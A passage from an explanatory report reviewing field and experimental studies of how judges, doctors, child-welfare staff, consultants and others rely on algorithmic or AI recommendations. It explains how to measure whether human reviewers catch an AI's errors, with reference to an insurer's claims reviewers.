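Many workplace studies measure productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks and took 19% longer on those where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to today's much stronger ones. Neither result shows how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

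Courts provide more detailed evidence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The PSA is far simpler than a modern AI model, but a judge reading its recommendation is in much the same position as a claims reviewer reading an AI's verdict.

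Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the PSA on real cases. Court staff calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment was effectively random.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions in 1,891 first arrests with the PSA's recommendations. The decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5). The share of cases given a signature bond barely changed, from 74.8% without the PSA to 74.4% with it, so that share alone would not have revealed the increase in agreement.

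A larger trial in Utah had a similar design. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges made the first decision online from written files, without a hearing. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. The table gives the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

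| Cases | PSA hidden from the judge | PSA shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA recommended release | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Dane County, all cases | 75% | 74% |
| Utah, PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, PSA recommended a stricter decision | 15% | 16% |
| Utah, all cases | 18% | 24% |

The PSA's recommendation existed before the judge decided, whether or not the judge saw it, so dividing the cases by recommendation keeps the randomisation. In both Dane County and Utah, showing judges the PSA raised agreement with it by about six points. In Dane County, the judge became more lenient where the PSA recommended release and stricter where it recommended bail, and the two changes cancelled out. The Utah judges were already much harsher than the PSA, so following it more often meant releasing more people.

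The insurer could also miss reliance if it counted only denials. An AI might prompt reviewers to pay some claims they would have denied and deny others they would have paid, leaving the total unchanged. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where it was hidden, so most of the agreement when it was shown was not reliance. The tutors similarly matched wrong labels they had not seen.

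### Whether the changed decisions were better

Following the PSA more often helps only if its recommendations are better than the decisions they replace. This is hard to check because the court later learns whether people given a signature bond committed a new crime, but nobody learns what people required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

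Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still reveal whether the judge's errors became more or less common. Count it as an error when the judge grants a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or requires cash bail from someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. The second kind of error is invisible. But because of the random assignment, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge releases one more of these people, there must be one fewer who faces cash bail needlessly. Therefore:

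change in errors = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

In the Dane County counts that Imai and colleagues published, for example, the number of people who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4 per 100 cases without the PSA to 21.3 with it. The number who received one and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1. Errors therefore fell by just under two per 100 cases, but the 95% interval runs from about nine fewer errors to 5.5 more.

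Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the characteristics of each case. They found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and concluded that the PSA's recommendations do not improve the judge's decisions. The simple calculation shows only that the trial did not detect an improvement, and a moderate one could still exist. The researchers describe their results as an illustration of the method because the trial's full data were not yet available.

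The calculation assumes that the PSA affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is plausible because few people would know or care whether the judge had seen a score. The calculation also weights both kinds of error equally, as any accuracy score does.

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues considered every possible outcome for the people whose behaviour was not observed and calculated the best and worst results that this policy could have produced. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge working alone required it in 25%. Even allowing for the unobserved outcomes, the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge alone. For violent crime, the judge alone was preferable if needless cash bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed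 by a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about what AI could do, because the model is now old and received only the information that goes into the PSA, while the judge also had the police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family.

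In Utah, the published percentages imply that 16.3% of people were rearrested within two years when the PSA was hidden from the judge and 17.1% when the judge saw it, a difference of 0.8 points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.3). For every 100 people, showing the PSA led judges to release about five more without cash bail, with perhaps one more person rearrested and possibly none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does.

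Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Utah trial. The more harmful they assume cash bail to be, the more often they find decisions made with the PSA to be better. Some of their other estimates, such as how a different decision rule would perform, assume that among cases with the same information in the file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave. The lottery cannot guarantee this. The assumption is more believable here than in most studies because the researchers had the same files as the judges. But they used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data, and it may have missed details that a judge noticed.

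Selective observation is easier to deal with in the insurer's case than in bail decisions. Appeals reveal only some of the insurer's mistakes, but an auditor can work out the right decision on a claim whatever the reviewer did. No audit can show how a defendant would have behaved under a different bail decision.

### Did doctors simply adopt the chatbot's output?

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned patients at two Chinese hospitals to use an LLM chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then produced a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Among the 2,069 patients analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used the chatbot without help and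 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it.

Faster consultations would be worrying if doctors were simply accepting the chatbot's diagnoses. To check for this, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 576 clinical notes about patients who had used the chatbot from 300 notes about patients who had not. Its F1 score, which combines the share of chatbot patients' notes it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.57. Since two-thirds of the notes came from chatbot patients, tossing a coin would have scored about the same. They call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

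The result does not support that conclusion. Suppose the chatbot and the doctor, each working alone, would reach the same diagnosis for 95 of 100 patients. If the doctor adopted all of the chatbot's diagnoses, only five notes would change, and each would contain a diagnosis that also appears in other patients' notes. The classifier compared notes about different people, so it would almost certainly miss these changes, even though the doctor would have accepted every mistake the chatbot made.

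The researchers also had doctors read the report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting it into their notes, which made copied text unlikely. A doctor could still read a diagnosis on the phone and type it in her usual style. The researchers separately compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the doctors in each group recorded, but not which ones.

Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. When the researchers compared the reports with doctors' notes, 66.7% of diagnoses agreed, at most 5.7% disagreed, and in the remaining cases the doctor had written no diagnosis. So when doctors wrote a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. Doctors may have followed the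 chatbot, or both may usually have been right.

The Dane County design could separate these explanations. Every patient would talk to the chatbot, but a lottery would decide which reports the doctors saw. If doctors' diagnoses matched 85% of the hidden reports and 92% of the visible ones, the difference would be the chatbot's influence. To tell whether doctors caught the chatbot's errors, researchers would also have to establish the correct diagnoses.

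### A software fault in child protection

To test whether people catch errors, researchers need cases in which the output was wrong. They can plant errors in a laboratory, as in the trial with AI-trained physicians, but it would be unethical to give staff false information about a child who may be in danger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) instead studied errors that had occurred by accident.

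Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had sometimes made the tool read parts of a family's record as zero. Researchers recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on the screen.

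Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after it arrived, but the rate for calls in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%. They did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

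Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. For most displayed scores, they treated families whose scores were too high much like families with correct scores.

These results show that staff used information other than the score. They could hear the call and look up the family's correct records, and they had done the job before the tool existed. But they may have reacted to an alarming call without realising that the score was wrong. The results do not show how much harm the wrong scores did. To measure that, researchers have to compare calls with the same correct score but different displayed scores.

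De-Arteaga and colleagues made such a comparison for calls that should have been mandatory. Staff investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, which suggests that the low scores did no harm. This result is causal only if the fault was as good as random among calls with the same correct score. Formally, if Y(s) is whether staff would investigate a call after seeing score s, then Y(s) must be unrelated to the displayed score among these calls.

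There is reason to doubt this, because the fault turned entries into zeros and so could lower scores only for families that had such entries. Suppose two groups of families both have a correct score of 18. The first group has long government records, and the fault lowers its displayed score to 12. The second has short records, and its score is displayed correctly. If staff saw the correct scores, they would investigate 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. When they see a 12 for the first group, they investigate only 60% of it. Both groups are then investigated at the same rate, so the fault looks harmless, although it has prevented one in seven of the first group's investigations.

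The researchers' recalculated scores create another possible problem. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about a family had changed since the call, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could reveal such information and raise the recalculated score. The original score would then look too low because staff had investigated, but the researchers want to know whether staff investigated despite the low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did, which is plausible. A test using only the errors caused by the false zeros would be stronger.

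Selective observation also affects the figures on services, because social workers visited only the families that staff had chosen to investigate. Nobody knows how many of the other families needed help. A "wrong" score here is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular child, and staff may find that error harder to notice because nothing in the official records contradicts the score.

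The study is still some of the best field evidence that people can compensate for an AI's errors. For the insurer, the main lesson may be that reviewers need easy access to the original file, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary could not compensate for its errors as the hotline staff did.

### Interventions added to an existing system

None of these studies shows whether the insurer's warning would work. To test that, researchers would have to show every reviewer the AI's output and vary something else, such as whether they see the warning. Such studies are rare partly because they require so much auditing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong verdicts from 70% to 60%, the insurer needs about 350 wrong verdicts in each group. That means auditing around 1,800 claims per group if the AI is wrong on one claim in five, and about 7,100 if it is wrong on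 one in 20. These are minimums, because several decisions by one reviewer provide less information than the same number by different reviewers.

Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment in a vending-machine business, where workers choose which drinks to stock. Workers followed an algorithm's advice more often when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. They may have had more confidence in advice they had helped to shape. But such advice may also be closer to what they would have chosen anyway, so they would agree with it more often without being more willing to defer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each worker would have stocked without advice. Following the advice more often is useful only if the recommended drinks sell better than the ones they replace.

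Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara, who received recommended prices for clearance sales but could set their own. The managers seemed to pay more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. Two interventions that drew their attention to revenue increased both adherence to the recommendations and revenue.

This is closer to what the insurer wants to know, because agreeing with the system does not by itself raise revenue. But the evidence comes from company records of seven clearance campaigns, not from random assignment. Managers may have learned to use the system better from one campaign to the next, and some seasons' clothes are easier to sell than others. Either could have raised revenue around the time of an intervention.

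Other organisations introduce an intervention and the AI together, so nobody can separate their effects. Allegheny County began requiring supervisors' approval to close high-risk calls when it introduced the risk scores. The rise in investigations of these calls could come from the scores, the extra effort of getting approval, or both.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a randomised trial at Georgia State University that has the same problem. Of 1,037 new students, 520 received a programme that combined computer alerts about students at risk, regular reviews of their degree plans, and support from specially trained advisers. The other 517 had the university's standard advisers. The programme raised the six-year graduation rate by seven percentage points. Since the alerts came with different advisers and more intensive support, the trial cannot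 show how much the alerts contributed or whether the training changed how advisers used them.

To look for signs that advisers knew things the algorithm did not, Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the help an adviser gave was related to a student's later results, after accounting for the information an algorithm could have had. Five of the 20 kinds of help passed the test at the 5% level. If all 20 were tested against one outcome, about one would pass by chance, so some of these relationships are probably real. Advisers' notes also mention money troubles and family circumstances that would not appear in a database. However, the researchers prove that this kind of data cannot establish that an adviser chose the right help for the right student. They also had no record of the original risk predictions, so they could not check when advisers followed or overrode them.

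The Chinese hospital trial randomised whether patients using the chatbot also got help from staff. The help made no significant difference to consultation times or to how useful doctors found the reports. But it went to the patients, who supplied information to the AI, and the doctors who had to judge the AI's output got no extra support. A trial for the insurer would instead randomise help for the reviewers.

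### Consultants and fact-checkers

Researchers can vary an intervention more easily in experiments with realistic tasks, because they know the right answers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The cases were invented and no client acted on the answers, so the study is better described as a realistic-task experiment with professionals than as a field experiment, though people often call it one.

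The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it. On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers designed another task, which involved combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that task, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right conclusion, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction.

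The comparison with consultants who had no AI is good evidence that wrong output can mislead skilled professionals on work they can do themselves. The comparison between the two AI groups is less certain. With about 125 people in each, the 95% interval for the introduction's effect runs from roughly 22 points worse to two points better, so it probably did not help much on this task but may not have done harm. The introduction taught people how to get more out of the AI, so a course on finding the AI's mistakes could have a different effect. Because everyone who attempted this task faced the same case, the result may depend on that case's particular trap.

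Online experiments can compare many more designs. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants to judge whether statements were true, and varied how much the participants were told about an AI's predictions. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's exact probability improved accuracy, and a simpler display with three levels of probability did about as well. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and left the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases improved accuracy very little.

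This is a useful idea for the insurer to test, though not where the law requires a person to review every denial. Agarwal and colleagues could compare five designs because they took the statements from a database that already recorded which were true. Their participants had no customers, colleagues or managers, any of which might change how people respond to the same display. No field study described here both varied how an organisation displayed its AI's output and measured whether staff made more correct decisions.

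### Few decision-makers and willing organisations

Field studies can include thousands of cases but very few decision-makers. The Dane County trial, whose data Raji and Liu used in their simulation, had only one judge. The 95% margin of 3.9 points around the rise in agreement applies only to that judge, and others may respond differently.

Suppose the effect of showing the PSA varies between judges with a standard deviation of six points. If a trial recruits its judges at random:

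variance for the average judge = variance from the sample of cases + (variance between judges ÷ number of judges)

With one judge, the margin for the average judge grows to about 12 points, so a 5.6-point rise in Dane County would be compatible with no effect elsewhere. With 20 judges sharing the same number of cases, the margin would be about five points. The six-point figure is an assumption, and a trial with one judge cannot test it. Carry-over between the judge's cases adds uncertainty.

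Five advisers delivered the Georgia State programme over the course of the trial, with only three working at a time. One or two exceptional advisers could account for much of its apparent success. Adding more students would not solve this, because they would still meet the same few advisers.

Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven universities that tested the programme to find significant benefits. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one of eleven independent trials would find a significant benefit on a given outcome. Georgia State may have run the programme better than the others did, but a reader who saw only its results would expect too much of the programme. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that Georgia State was the exception.

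Volunteers can cause similar problems within an organisation. Tao and colleagues report that doctors who took part in the chatbot trial saw 15% more patients per shift than doctors who did not. They matched the two groups on specialty, seniority and a few other characteristics, but the lottery assigned patients, not doctors. Doctors who were efficient or keen on new technology may have been more willing to take part. The finding that consultations were shorter is better evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned patients.

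Organisations also decide whether outsiders may study them. Allegheny County disclosed its software fault and shared its data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon. A county where staff had followed the wrong scores into serious mistakes would have had more reason not to disclose the fault. If openness goes with good records, experienced staff and supervisors who tolerate disagreement with the software, the published cases will make human oversight look better than it usually is. An insurer with high staff turnover and strict targets for closing claims should expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors than the hotline staff did, and audit their decisions before relying on them.
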